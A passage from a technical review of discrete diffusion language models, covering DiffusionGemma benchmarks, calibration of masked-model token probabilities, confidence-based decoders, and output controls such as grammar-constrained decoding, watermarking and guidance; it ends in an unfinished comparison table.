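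*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares DiffusionGemma with several of the other models. Test scores are percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and MGSM contains primary-school mathematics problems in several languages.

| | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4, with drafting | LLaDA 2.1 Flash | Nemotron Diffusion 14B | Mercury 2, high effort |
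|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Random tokens | None | Masks | Masks | Undisclosed |
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.2 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 47.0 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.1 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 28.6 | 79.4 |
| MGSM | 84.8 | 92.9 | 6.8 | 69.3 | 91.9 |
| Tokens per call | 19.7 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.8 | – |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 303 | 375 | 49 | 600 |

These figures are weak evidence on whether masks or random tokens are better, because the models differ in size, training data and starting point. The speeds are not strictly comparable, because LLaDA ran on eight newer chips, Nemotron on one H100 with more precise and therefore slower arithmetic, and Mercury through a public interface. LLaDA solved 80% of competition problems but failed 93% of the primary-school ones in MGSM, so something probably went wrong in that test, perhaps with the format of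 the answers.

Nemotron's figure of 1.8 tokens per call is well below NVIDIA's own claims. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, NVIDIA reports two to eight times the throughput of comparable autoregressive models, which would be hard to reach at that rate. NVIDIA may have used a different model size or a different mode, such as the one in which Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion drafts text by diffusion and checks it autoregressively.

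DiffusionGemma can still generate autoregressively, one token at a time, which helps separate the quality lost to diffusion from the quality lost to retraining. In autoregressive mode it scores 84.2 on AIME, so of the 19 points it lost against Gemma 4, about 15 come from generating by diffusion and only 4 from the retraining. On LiveCodeBench it scores 71.4 in autoregressive mode, so most of the loss on that benchmark comes from the retraining.

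Because a model this prominent uses random tokens, the field's move is more accurately described as one to discrete diffusion than to masks. Masking is the most common form of discrete diffusion, but Kuleshov and colleagues still treat the choice between masks and random tokens as an open problem. They say masked models usually train faster and reach better perplexities, while models with random tokens are easier to steer and better suited to fast generation.

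### What an outside user can inspect

Anyone with suitable hardware can download LLaDA, Dream, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion or DiffusionGemma and record every draft and probability distribution, though the standard software may not do this by default. For example, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, returns nothing while DiffusionGemma is working on a block, then outputs all 256 tokens at once (vLLM, *DiffusionGemma*, 2026). But vLLM keeps the current draft and the previous step's probabilities in the chip's memory, so a programmer can change the code to save them.

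DiffusionGemma and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion can also compute the exact probability of a whole text in their autoregressive mode. That probability may not apply to their diffusion mode, because the same weights may make different texts likely when used for diffusion.

Mercury's users can see only what Inception Labs returns through its programming interface, which follows OpenAI's format. That format has an optional field for token log-probabilities, but Inception Labs' *Create a chat completion*, the reference page for Mercury's chat interface, lists no such field in either the request or the reply. A reply contains the text, the reason generation stopped, token counts and, on request, a summary of the model's reasoning. A setting called "diffusing" shows "the diffusion effect" as the text arrives, but it is unclear from the page whether this displays the model's real intermediate drafts or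 only an animation.

Mercury does compute the missing probabilities, but Inception's interface doesn't return them. Khanna and colleagues define the model's denoiser as a distribution over clean text given noisy text, and the interface lets users set a temperature between 0.5 and 1, which would have no meaning without probabilities to adjust. A user could send the same prompt hundreds of times and count the answers, but this would give only the frequencies of finished answers, not the probability the model assigned to a particular word at a particular step.

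## Can a masked model's token probabilities be read as confidence?

When LLaDA or Dream gives a word a probability of 0.98, the number describes only how likely the word is given the text visible at that moment, not a 98% chance that the word is right. Experiments from 2026 found that these probabilities were far higher than the models' accuracy on most tasks.

### What the number means

At a masked position, the softmax estimates how likely each token is, given the visible text and averaged over everything that is still hidden:

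p(token here | visible text) = Σ p(token here, tokens in the other blanks | visible text)

The probability of a token at one masked position is a sum over every way of filling the other blanks. Cai and Li (2026), in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models*, call the resulting distributions conditional marginals and note that the true marginals give the best possible score on the training objective.

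Suppose the text is "She moved to ▢ ▢", and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely and the only options. A perfect model then gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each at the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each at the second. These numbers change as soon as the program fills a blank, so each word in "New York" has several probabilities:

| When someone reads the probability | "New" | "York" |
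|---|---|---|
| While both positions are blank | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| As the program fills each word, "New" first | 0.5 | 1 |
| As the program fills each word, "York" first | 1 | 0.5 |
| Afterwards, with only that word masked again | 1 | 1 |

All of these probabilities are correct. The last row shows only that the two words belong together, not that the choice of city was 50/50. In the two middle rows, the numbers multiply to 0.5, the true probability of "New York". The probability to record is therefore usually the one a word has when the program fills it in.

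Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, and Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, both record this number. Jiang and Park contrast it with the average used in earlier work, which took the probabilities from one extra pass of the model over the finished text. In that pass, the model can see context that was missing when the program chose most of the words.

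### Drawing two words at once

If the program fills both blanks in the same step, it draws each word independently. It writes "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York" a quarter of the time each, so half of its names are wrong, which is the same problem as with "she sell". If the program fills only the first blank and runs the denoiser again, the second blank has only one candidate left, so the name is always real.

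The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true pairs and the independent draws measures the error. Each real name has a true probability of 0.5, but independent draws produce it with a probability of only 0.25, so the error is log(0.5/0.25), or 0.69 nats.

The problem quickly gets worse with more blanks. *Provably adaptive sampling with uniform and remasking discrete diffusion models* (Dmitriev, Huang and Wei, 2026) uses the example of a string that is either all zeros or all ones. With 20 positions, independent draws produce one of the two valid strings about once in 524,000 attempts. But a single visible digit determines all the others, so filling one position first and then the rest takes only two steps.

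Better training can't remove this error. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) tested parallel draws on artificial data whose exact probabilities were known, so the predictions contained no mistakes. The data were blocks of bits that had to satisfy a parity constraint, such as containing an even number of ones. When the data had little noise, close to 50% of the blocks drawn in parallel were incoherent. The error disappeared when the program listed every combination of bits and drew each block as a whole. Listing every combination is impractical for ordinary text, because even two words from a vocabulary of 50,000 have 2.5 billion combinations.

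Always taking the most probable word at each position doesn't help either. Suppose "New York" has a probability of 0.40, "Los Angeles" 0.35 and "Los Alamos" 0.25. The most probable first word is "Los", at 0.60, and the most probable second word is "York", at 0.40. Filling both positions at once gives "Los York", which has a probability of zero. If the program fills in "Los" first and then recomputes the probabilities for the second position, it writes "Los Angeles", which is a real city but less likely than "New York".

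*Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) adds that the model's predictions for blanks far from any visible text become very similar, so a parallel draw may produce the same word twice in a row. *Query-Efficient Rejection Sampling for Parallel Masked Diffusion* (2026) is about a correction called rejection sampling, in which a program draws several tokens together and discards some of the draws so that the rest have the right frequencies. In the example, it would keep "New York" and discard "New Angeles". But the program needs extra calls to the network to find out how probable each combination is.

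### How decoders use confidence

Most programs instead use the model's probabilities to decide which blanks to fill. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules. The first fills the blank whose top candidate has the highest probability, the second fills the blank with the lowest entropy, and the third fills the blank with the largest difference in probability between its top two candidates.

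The rules can rank blanks differently. Suppose one blank has "on" at 0.50, "in" at 0.49 and a third word at 0.01, while another has "fish" at 0.45 and eleven other words at 0.05 each. The first blank has the higher top probability and the lower entropy (0.74 against 2.01), but the second has the larger margin (0.40 against 0.01).

With a perfect model and one blank filled per step, the order of filling them would make no difference, but real models predict some blanks much better than others. When Ben-Hamu and colleagues filled one blank at a time with LLaDA, all three rules beat a random order. Performance on short Python problems fell as they raised the fixed number of blanks filled per step from 1 to 16.

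Their EB-Sampler chooses the number at each step. It sorts the blanks by one of the three rules and fills as many as it can while

(sum of their entropies) − (largest entropy) ≤ γ

where γ is a small number that the user sets. The left side is an upper limit on the error from drawing the tokens independently, provided that the model's predictions are accurate. For "New York" and "Los Angeles", each blank has an entropy of 0.69, so the left side is 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69, exactly the error calculated above. With γ at 0.1, the program fills only one of the two. DiffusionGemma's rule for accepting tokens, with its limit of 0.1, amounts to the same formula.

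On two coding and two mathematics benchmarks, this made LLaDA and Dream about two to three times faster without loss of performance. The rule can be too cautious, because two uncertain words may not depend on each other. It also relies on the model's own entropies, so it accepts a wrong word if the model is certain of it.

Cai and Li proved a guarantee for a closely related rule, which keeps filling blanks until their total entropy exceeds a limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected number of steps is proportional to

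(entropy of the text) / (error allowed)

The all-zeros-or-all-ones string has an entropy of 0.69 nats however long it is, so the number of steps barely grows with its length. The guarantee is of little use for open-ended prose. The autoregressive model's perplexity of 17.5 on web text, quoted earlier, corresponds to about 2.9 nats per token. Even if the true entropy is only half of that, 1,000 tokens have more than 1,400 nats of entropy, and with one nat of error allowed, the formula gives more steps than the 1,000 needed to fill the blanks one at a time. The guarantee is more useful when the prompt nearly determines the answer, as it often does in coding.

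Other decoders try to estimate which blanks depend on each other. *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) builds on a rule from Zoabi and others that lowers a blank's priority if other likely choices have similar distributions. Similarity is a poor guide in the city example because the two blanks share no candidate words. The formula therefore treats them as unrelated, although each word completely determines the other.

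Filling the most confident blanks first can also put them in the wrong order for reasoning. *The Confidence Shortcut* shows this with sums of long numbers, where the model fills in digits that seem easy locally before computing what they depend on. In 347 + 255, for instance, the first digit looks like a 5 because 3 + 2 = 5, but a carry from the last column passes through the middle one and makes it a 6. The paper argues that training a model to match this confidence-based order makes the problem worse.

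In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that favouring high-confidence tokens improves a single answer but makes repeated attempts less varied, so extra attempts help less than they could.

### How often confident answers are right

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

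Few studies have measured whether token probabilities reflect confidence in large diffusion models, and most are from 2026. They first have to combine an answer's token probabilities into one score. Jiang and Park, and Yadav and colleagues, both use the geometric mean, which multiplies the n recorded probabilities and takes the nth root. This score can be very high even if the model was guessing at the decisive point. For example, an answer with 99 tokens at 1.0 and one at 0.3 scores 0.988.

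Jiang and Park tested Dream on six tasks, including two sets of Python problems (MBPP and HumanEval), two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH500), and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. All figures are percentages, and accuracy was measured with the usual decoder, which uses a confidence threshold.

| Task | Accuracy | Calibration error, usual decoder | Calibration error, lowest entropy first | Calibration error, Bayesian decoder |
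|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 97.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| MBPP | 57.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 23.5 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 24.8 |
| MATH500 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 42.7 |
| Countdown | 18.9 | 66.5 | 60.1 | 29.0 |

The first two columns add up to nearly the same total on every task except Sudoku. If almost all the error is overconfidence, that total is Dream's average confidence, which stayed between 85% and 88% on those tasks while its accuracy ranged from 19% to 76%. A user can therefore learn very little from Dream's confidence about which tasks it can do.

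The Bayesian decoder in the last column is Jiang and Park's own method. It runs several copies of the model with slightly different weights and averages their predictions, so a word counts as certain only if the copies broadly agree. The figures are for settings chosen to favour accuracy. Other settings lowered the calibration error on MBPP to 16.3 but reduced accuracy by about one point. The extra model calls made evaluation on HumanEval 1.3 to 4 times slower.

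Even badly calibrated scores could be useful if correct answers scored higher than wrong ones, because a user could then discard the lowest-scoring answers. Yadav and colleagues tested this on 400 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, first with clean text and then with some neighbouring letters swapped. With the typos, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 56% to 37%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. The calibration error, which here is the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.43 to 0.61.

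The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Model | Kind | Clean text | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| Dream 7B | Masked | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3 8B | Autoregressive | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 0.624 | 0.612 |

Both autoregressive models rank their answers better than both masked ones on text with typos, but on clean text LLaDA beats Qwen. Llama's calibration error with typos, 0.58, is nearly as bad as LLaDA's. So diffusion is not the only cause of the overconfidence, and with only four models it is hard to say how much diffusion contributes.

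Rescaling the scores reduced LLaDA's calibration error from 0.61 to 0.13, but it can't change how the scores rank the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model silently turns a garbled question into a coherent one and then solves that version consistently. Its confidence would then measure how well the answer fits together rather than whether it is correct.

If a token's probability reflects how well it fits the surrounding text rather than whether it is true, that is also a problem for methods that check a finished answer by reconstructing it. In *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues compute the probability of regenerating the answer's tokens given the full text. *Reasoning on the Manifold* describes a check that masks parts of the answer and tests whether the model recovers them. Both could catch an answer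 that contradicts itself, but they might pass one that is consistent and wrong, just as "York" can have a probability of 1 after "New" in a sentence about someone who actually moved to Los Angeles.

LLaDA's internal activations still contain some information about whether an answer is correct. Yadav and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them, which raised the ranking score with typos from 0.575 to 0.665, but it needed labelled examples for each new task and helped on only five of eleven benchmarks. Generating one more answer and checking whether the two agreed gave a higher score of 0.711, and generating ten more answers gave 0.842.

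Generating many answers takes a lot of computation, so Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, looked for signs of uncertainty in a single run. They measured how much the average quality of the answers improves when the least certain ones are discarded, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is ideal. On eight datasets, the probabilities recorded as the model filled in each word scored 0.33 for LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA. Methods that were designed for autoregressive models and use only probabilities or attention patterns scored 0.09 to 0.15. The best existing method that needs no labelled data, which compares many generated answers, scored 0.36.

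The first figure worked better when combined with a measure of how far the model's earlier drafts differed in meaning from its final answer. The combination performed almost as well as the methods that generate many answers, and added about a hundredth as much running time. So the recorded probabilities are useful for choosing which answers to check, even though their absolute values are misleading.

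### The missing probability of a whole answer

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the standard confidence score for an autoregressive model is the chain-rule probability of the whole answer, often adjusted for length. A masked model has no equivalent that takes as little compute.

The product of the recorded probabilities accounts for only one of the many orders in which the program could have filled in the text. Turok and colleagues' exact method has to replay every step, and its result applies only to the fixed filling rule it was computed for. For example, the probability of "New York" is 0.5 if the program fills one blank at a time and 0.25 if it fills both at once.

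So researchers usually estimate the likelihood bound instead. LLaDA's developers proposed masking a random number of tokens in a finished answer and computing the same fill-in-the-blank loss used in training. Vazhentsev and colleagues also use this estimator.

Half the time, the program masks only one word of "New York", and the visible word determines the masked one, so the estimate is 0. The other half of the time, it masks both words, and the estimate is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. The average is 0.69, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.5. But a single estimate corresponds to a probability of either 1 or 0.25, so getting close to 0.5 requires averaging many estimates, each with its own call to the network.

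Averaging removes the noise but not the gap between the bound and the true likelihood. Casado Noguerales and colleagues proved that the average bound measures the difference between entire paths, from pure noise to finished text. A model can therefore get a worse score for taking unusual paths, even if it produces the right texts in the right proportions. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' test, the estimate was also less useful for spotting bad answers, scoring 0.26 against 0.33 for the probabilities recorded during generation.

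The noise matters for multiple-choice tests, where researchers often compare the probabilities of the possible answers. Suppose "New York" has a probability of 0.5, "Los Angeles" 0.3 and "San Diego" 0.2. With one random masking for each option, the estimate for "New York" is 1 if one word is masked and 0.25 if both are. For "Los Angeles" it is 1 or 0.09. A quarter of the time, "Los Angeles" gets 1 and "New York" gets 0.25, so the less likely answer scores higher. Masking the same positions in both options prevents this reversal, although they tie whenever only one word is masked.

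If the options are single letters such as A, B, C and D, there is only one blank, and its softmax gives the model's exact probability for each letter. But these probabilities may still be badly calibrated. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) used LLaDA's scores at masked positions to classify texts and found calibration errors typically between 0.4 and 0.7 before correction.

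Reinforcement learning is harder still. The model writes several answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Common methods measure how much an answer's probability has changed by dividing its new probability by its probability when the model wrote it. Suppose the probability hasn't changed, but noise makes the logarithm of this ratio +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance. The noise averages to zero in the logarithm, but the ratio is 1.65 or 0.61, which averages 1.13 instead of 1. Training would therefore respond to a change that never happened.

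Developers have dealt with this in different ways. LLaDA 1.5 learned from pairs of better and worse answers using variance-reduced preference optimization. Among other things, this method uses the same random masks for the model in training and for the older copy it is compared with, which cancels much of the noise. The d1 method, from 2025, masks the whole answer and multiplies the token probabilities from a single pass. This takes little compute and doesn't mask the answer at random, but it treats the words as independent, so it would give "New York" a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

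## Which controls over the output does a discrete model allow?

Most of the usual controls on autoregressive models change token probabilities before a token is drawn, and masked models allow this too. Temperature and simple token bans carry over almost unchanged, but grammar constraints and watermarks need a redesign because they rely on everything to the left being finished. Keeping chosen words fixed in the middle of a text becomes easier. Gradient steering, the main attraction of Diffusion-LM, can only be approximated.

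### Temperature

Temperature and top-k both act on one position at a time, so a masked model can use them at every blank. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

Top-k prevents fewer errors, though. In the earlier example, "She moved to ▢ ▢", "New" and "Angeles" are each among the top two tokens for their positions, so top-2 still allows "New Angeles" if the program fills both blanks at once.

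The usable range of temperatures may also be narrow. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) tested only temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 because diffusion models tended to produce unstable or degenerate text outside that range. The range can't be a strict limit, since other researchers have run LLaDA and Dream at 0.2 and 0.5.

Sampling from a masked model also involves choosing which blank to fill next, and token temperature has little effect on that choice. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec et al., 2026) gives the example of a Python function that could use either of two libraries. The model's predictions are uncertain about which library to import but very confident about words in the function body that fit only one of them. If the sampler fills the most confident blanks first, the body determines the library before the import line is filled, so repeated samples all use the same library.

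Their remedy is a second temperature for positions. The program picks a blank with probability proportional to

(confidence)^(1/T)

The position temperature T controls how strongly the program favours confident blanks when it chooses which to fill first. If three blanks have confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a T of 1 gives them a 50%, 33% and 17% chance of going first. At 0.5 the chances are 64%, 29% and 7%, and near 0 the program always takes the most confident blank. With T at 1, LLaDA and Dream came close to left-to-right generation in how often at least one of many attempts solved a problem, on all four mathematics and coding benchmarks except for Dream on HumanEval. Filling the blanks in a completely random order did much worse on code.

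The early continuous models had no token-sampling step for temperature to adjust, but CDCD and Plaid did have logits that it could rescale. If "cat" has a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31, which moves the average embedding toward "cat". Plaid originally rescaled the score instead. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, Yang and colleagues found that this worked much worse than rescaling the logits when there were few denoising steps.

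### Banning and favouring words

A program can ban a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, as MDLM does with the mask symbol, or favour it by adding a constant to the logit. Adding 1 multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7. Both methods work at any masked position. But favouring a token can also make the model more confident at that position, so a decoder that fills the most confident positions first may place the token earlier. The token may also appear twice, because tokens in the same step are drawn independently.

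Banning a word can also leave a model with no good word to write. Suppose "Angeles" is banned from the second blank of "She moved to ▢ ▢". A model that fills the first blank first will write "Los" half the time and then have no good word for the second. Autoregressive models have the same problem, but a masked model can avoid it by filling the restricted blank first, writing "York" and then "New" before it.

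*Score Mismatch and Set-Constrained Sampling in Zero-Shot Conditional Discrete Diffusion* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method. The method first chooses the words for all the restricted positions, using probabilities calculated from the model's outputs, and then fills in the rest. It is less useful for a ban that covers the whole text, because every position is then restricted.

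Forbidding a phrase is harder than forbidding a single word. To forbid "New York" but allow both words separately, an autoregressive sampler only has to ban "York" after "New". A masked sampler must also ban "New" directly before a "York" that is already in place, and it must not sample the two words side by side in the same step.

### Making the output fit a grammar

Programs often exchange data as JSON, a text format with strict punctuation. When an autoregressive model writes JSON, a parser (software that checks text against a grammar) reads the text so far and works out which tokens may come next. The model can then choose only from those tokens.

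Suppose a masked model has reached `{"age": ▢ ▢}`, and an age must have two digits, either bare or in quotes. The token `2"` is legal in the second blank if the first holds `"4`, but not if it holds `4`. An ordinary parser can't read past the first blank, so it can't determine whether `2"` is legal in the second.

*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) solved this for rules that a regular expression can describe. It converts the expression into a finite automaton, which reads tokens in order and is always in one of a fixed number of states, such as "inside quotes". For each position and state, DINGO stores only the most probable sequence of tokens that leads there.

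Suppose the model gives `"4` a probability of 0.55 and `4` 0.45 in the first blank, and `2` 0.70 and `2"` 0.30 in the second:

| State | After the first blank | After the second blank | Can `}` come next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a bare number | 0.45 | 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315 | Yes |
| Inside quotes | 0.55 | 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.385 | No |
| After closing quotes | – | 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.165 | Yes |

Taking the most probable token in each blank gives `"42`, with no closing quote. A greedy program that fixes `"4` first and then applies the rule produces `"42"`, which has probability 0.165. DINGO picks the most probable legal state, which gives `42`, with probability 0.315. It can multiply the token probabilities because the model's predictions within one step are independent. If a blank will stay masked for now, DINGO treats it as matching any token and checks that a legal completion still exists.

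On a benchmark where each task comes with its own JSON schema (a description of the required fields), LLaDA's output fitted the schema 87% of the time without constraints, and Dream's did 85% of the time. DINGO raised both rates to 100% and added at most 0.15 seconds to runs of six to seven seconds. The greedy method lowered the rates below the unconstrained level, to 78% for LLaDA and 30% for Dream, often because it produced a valid beginning that never became a complete JSON object.

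Regular expressions can't describe unlimited nesting, such as lists inside lists or the brackets of a C++ program, which requires a context-free grammar. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) presents a way to enforce such a grammar on text that still has gaps. Each time the model proposes a token, all the texts that could result from filling the remaining gaps form a regular language, and a program tests whether any of them satisfies the grammar. If none does, the program rejects the token and the model proposes another.

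In the partial JSON output `{"ages": [▢ ▢ ▢`, a `}` in the first blank would give `[}`, which is invalid however the other blanks are filled, so the program rejects it. A `}` in the third blank is allowed because a `]` can still go between the `[` and the `}`. After 100 rejections, the program stops using the model's proposals and inserts a legal completion built from the grammar.

With that fallback, every JSON output from the four models tested was valid. The median run took 30% longer, and the slowest took almost three times as long. Valid output can still be wrong. With constraints and the fallback, 99.2% of the C++ programs from DreamCoder, a version of Dream for programming, were valid, but only 5.2% passed their tests, compared with 3.7% without constraints.

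Mündler and colleagues' test also treats every gap as if it could hold any number of tokens. It would accept `{▢ 42}`, which the model could not validly complete because a field name and a colon need more than one token. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the predictions that a masked model makes for all the blanks at once. When the model proposes a token, the paper's program, LAVE, fills the earlier blanks with up to ten different samples from those predictions, runs an ordinary parser on each result, and accepts the token if at least one passes. LAVE sometimes rejects a token that would have worked, but in a trial on partly masked C++ programs, ten samples were enough to find a legal filling at least 97% of the time.

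Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 272 JSON tasks. Validity and correctness are percentages for a single attempt, and the times are averages over four models.

| Method | LLaDA, valid | Dream, valid | LLaDA, correct | Dream, correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.4 | 86.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 | 1.00× |
| Forced left-to-right order | 94.9 | 96.8 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 1.65× |
| Mündler and colleagues | 94.8 | 94.9 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 1.09× |
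| LAVE | 99.5 | 99.0 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 1.03× |

The constraints help most when the model generates many tokens per step. With 16 steps for up to 256 tokens, 7.8% of Dream's outputs were valid without constraints and 76.3% were valid with LAVE. With one token per step, constrained LLaDA and Dream reached 99.6% and 100%, the same rates as constrained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Masked models therefore no longer seem to be at a disadvantage in producing valid JSON.

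DINGO finds the most probable legal text, whereas *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) samples legal texts in proportion to their probabilities at each step. But *Twist, Don't Tilt* proves that sampling correctly at every step can still produce finished texts in the wrong proportions.

A model might write `42` 30% of the time and `"42"` 70% of the time, and never break the rule. While both positions are blank, it gives the bare tokens a probability of 0.3 each and the quoted ones 0.7 each. The constrained program multiplies these, getting 0.09 for `42` and 0.49 for `"42"`, so it starts a bare number only 16% of the time, even though the model's output needed no constraint. The paper's correction runs several copies of the generation and reweights them. In this example, it would divide the weight of the bare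 version by 0.3 and that of the quoted version by 0.7, which restores the original 30% and 70%.

### Watermarks

A watermark lets someone check whether a particular model wrote a text. The popular red-green scheme uses the preceding token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, a 275-token text by a human should contain about 69 green tokens, and fewer than 1 in 100 such texts would contain 87 or more.

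A masked model often fills a position while the preceding one is still blank, so there is no token from which to make the lists. One workaround is to watermark a token only if its left neighbour is already visible, but this covers only half the tokens when the program fills one blank at a time in random order.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's predictions for the missing neighbour instead. Suppose the model predicts that the preceding blank is "cat" with probability 0.6 or "dog" with probability 0.4, and "sleeps" is green only after "cat". If δ is 4, the program adds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to the logit of "sleeps".

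It also favours tokens that are likely to make their right neighbour green. If choosing "cat" would put 70% of the next position's probability on green tokens and "dog" would put 40% there, "cat" gets an extra 2.8 and "dog" an extra 1.6. Together,

new probability ∝ p(token) × exp(δ × chance this token is green) × exp(δ × chance the next token is green)

The detector works as before. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 99% of watermarked texts from both LLaDA and Dream, whose texts averaged 275 and 213 tokens respectively. With the workaround, it caught 63% and 49%. The watermark lowered LLaDA's average benchmark accuracy from 59.4% to 56.0% but barely changed Dream's. It survived random changes to up to 30% of the words, but paraphrasing weakened it.

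A simpler option is to use one green list for the whole text, which doesn't depend on neighbouring tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that such watermarks are much easier to forge or remove. Their experiments covered only masked models, and *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the area as only beginning. A model like DiffusionGemma would pose a slightly different problem, because the preceding position always holds a token, though possibly a random one that the program later replaces.

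### Fixing words in the middle

An autoregressive model normally fills a gap using only the text before it. To let models use the text after the gap too, developers train some of them on rearranged text, with the ending placed before the missing middle. This works well for one gap and less well for several. When Mündler and colleagues removed pieces of short C++ programs, the largest model they tested, DeepSeek Coder 33B, produced working code 70% of the time with one gap, 30% with two and 13% with three. Part of the drop may reflect how much of the program was missing, and no diffusion model was given the same test.

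A masked model can fill blanks around visible words without special training, because it was trained to do this. Huang and colleagues proved that holding the known words fixed adds no extra error in a masked model.

A uniform-state model, which corrupts text with random tokens, can mistake a word the user has fixed for noise. It is trained on texts in which every position is equally likely to be corrupted, so early in generation it treats any word as probably noise. In the four-token vocabulary from earlier, suppose each position has a 10% chance of having escaped corruption and the four tokens were equally likely in the original text. A visible "all" is then the original token only 32.5% of the time. The model applies the same probability to an "all" that the user has fixed, even though that one is certainly right.

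One limitation of plain masked models is that the user must decide how many blanks to leave. For example, "New York" won't fit into one blank.

### Guidance without small changes

A classifier can learn to recognise toxic or cheerful sentences, which no grammar can define. Diffusion-LM used classifiers to steer its output through small changes to word vectors, but discrete tokens can't be changed in small steps to follow a gradient. *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024) states that the score functions used in continuous guidance "are not defined" for discrete states.

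Classifier-free guidance survives this change easily. Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, run the denoiser with and without the requirement y and combine the two probabilities for each token:

p(token | text, y)^γ × p(token | text)^(1−γ)

They then rescale the results to sum to 1. A γ of 1 gives the ordinary conditional model, and higher values strengthen the effect of the requirement. Suppose "sushi" has a probability of 0.5 with the requirement and 0.2 without it, while "pizza" has 0.5 with it and 0.8 without it. With γ at 2, "sushi" gets 0.5²/0.2 = 1.25 and "pizza" gets 0.5²/0.8 = 0.31, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. This is the calculation SED used on its vectors, applied to log-probabilities. It also works for autoregressive models.

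Using a separate classifier is harder. Schiff and colleagues multiply each token's probability by the classifier's score for the text with that token in place:

p(y | text with this token)^γ × p(token | text)

Scoring every possible single-token replacement with a classifier would take 3.2 million classifier calls at every denoising step for a text of 64 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000. A shortcut is to treat each token as a one-hot vector and use the classifier's gradient to estimate the effect of every replacement from a single pass. These estimates may be badly wrong, because a gradient is accurate for small changes and replacing a token is a large one. Diffusion-LM could take a small step in continuous embedding space and then recompute the gradient. The shortcut also adjusts each position separately, as if the choices didn't affect each other.

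Masks add a further difficulty, because a plain masked model can't correct a word after guidance has led it astray. Schiff and colleagues therefore also built a uniform-state model, UDLM. In one experiment the models had to write DNA typical of a given species, and a classifier judged the results (1 is best):

| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
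| MDLM, masked | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| UDLM, random tokens | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The gap was wider when a separate classifier steered the models toward molecules with many rings. UDLM produced 897 valid molecules out of 1,024 attempts, compared with 281 for an autoregressive model with FUDGE and 113 for MDLM. But DNA has a tiny vocabulary, and UDLM predicted text less well than MDLM when the vocabulary was about 30,000 tokens. None of the guidance experiments used ordinary language, so they can't show whether discrete guidance matches Diffusion-LM's results with syntax trees.

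The table compares the controls across the three kinds of model. "Early continuous" refers to the models of 2022 and 2023.

| Control | Autoregressive | Masked | Early continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
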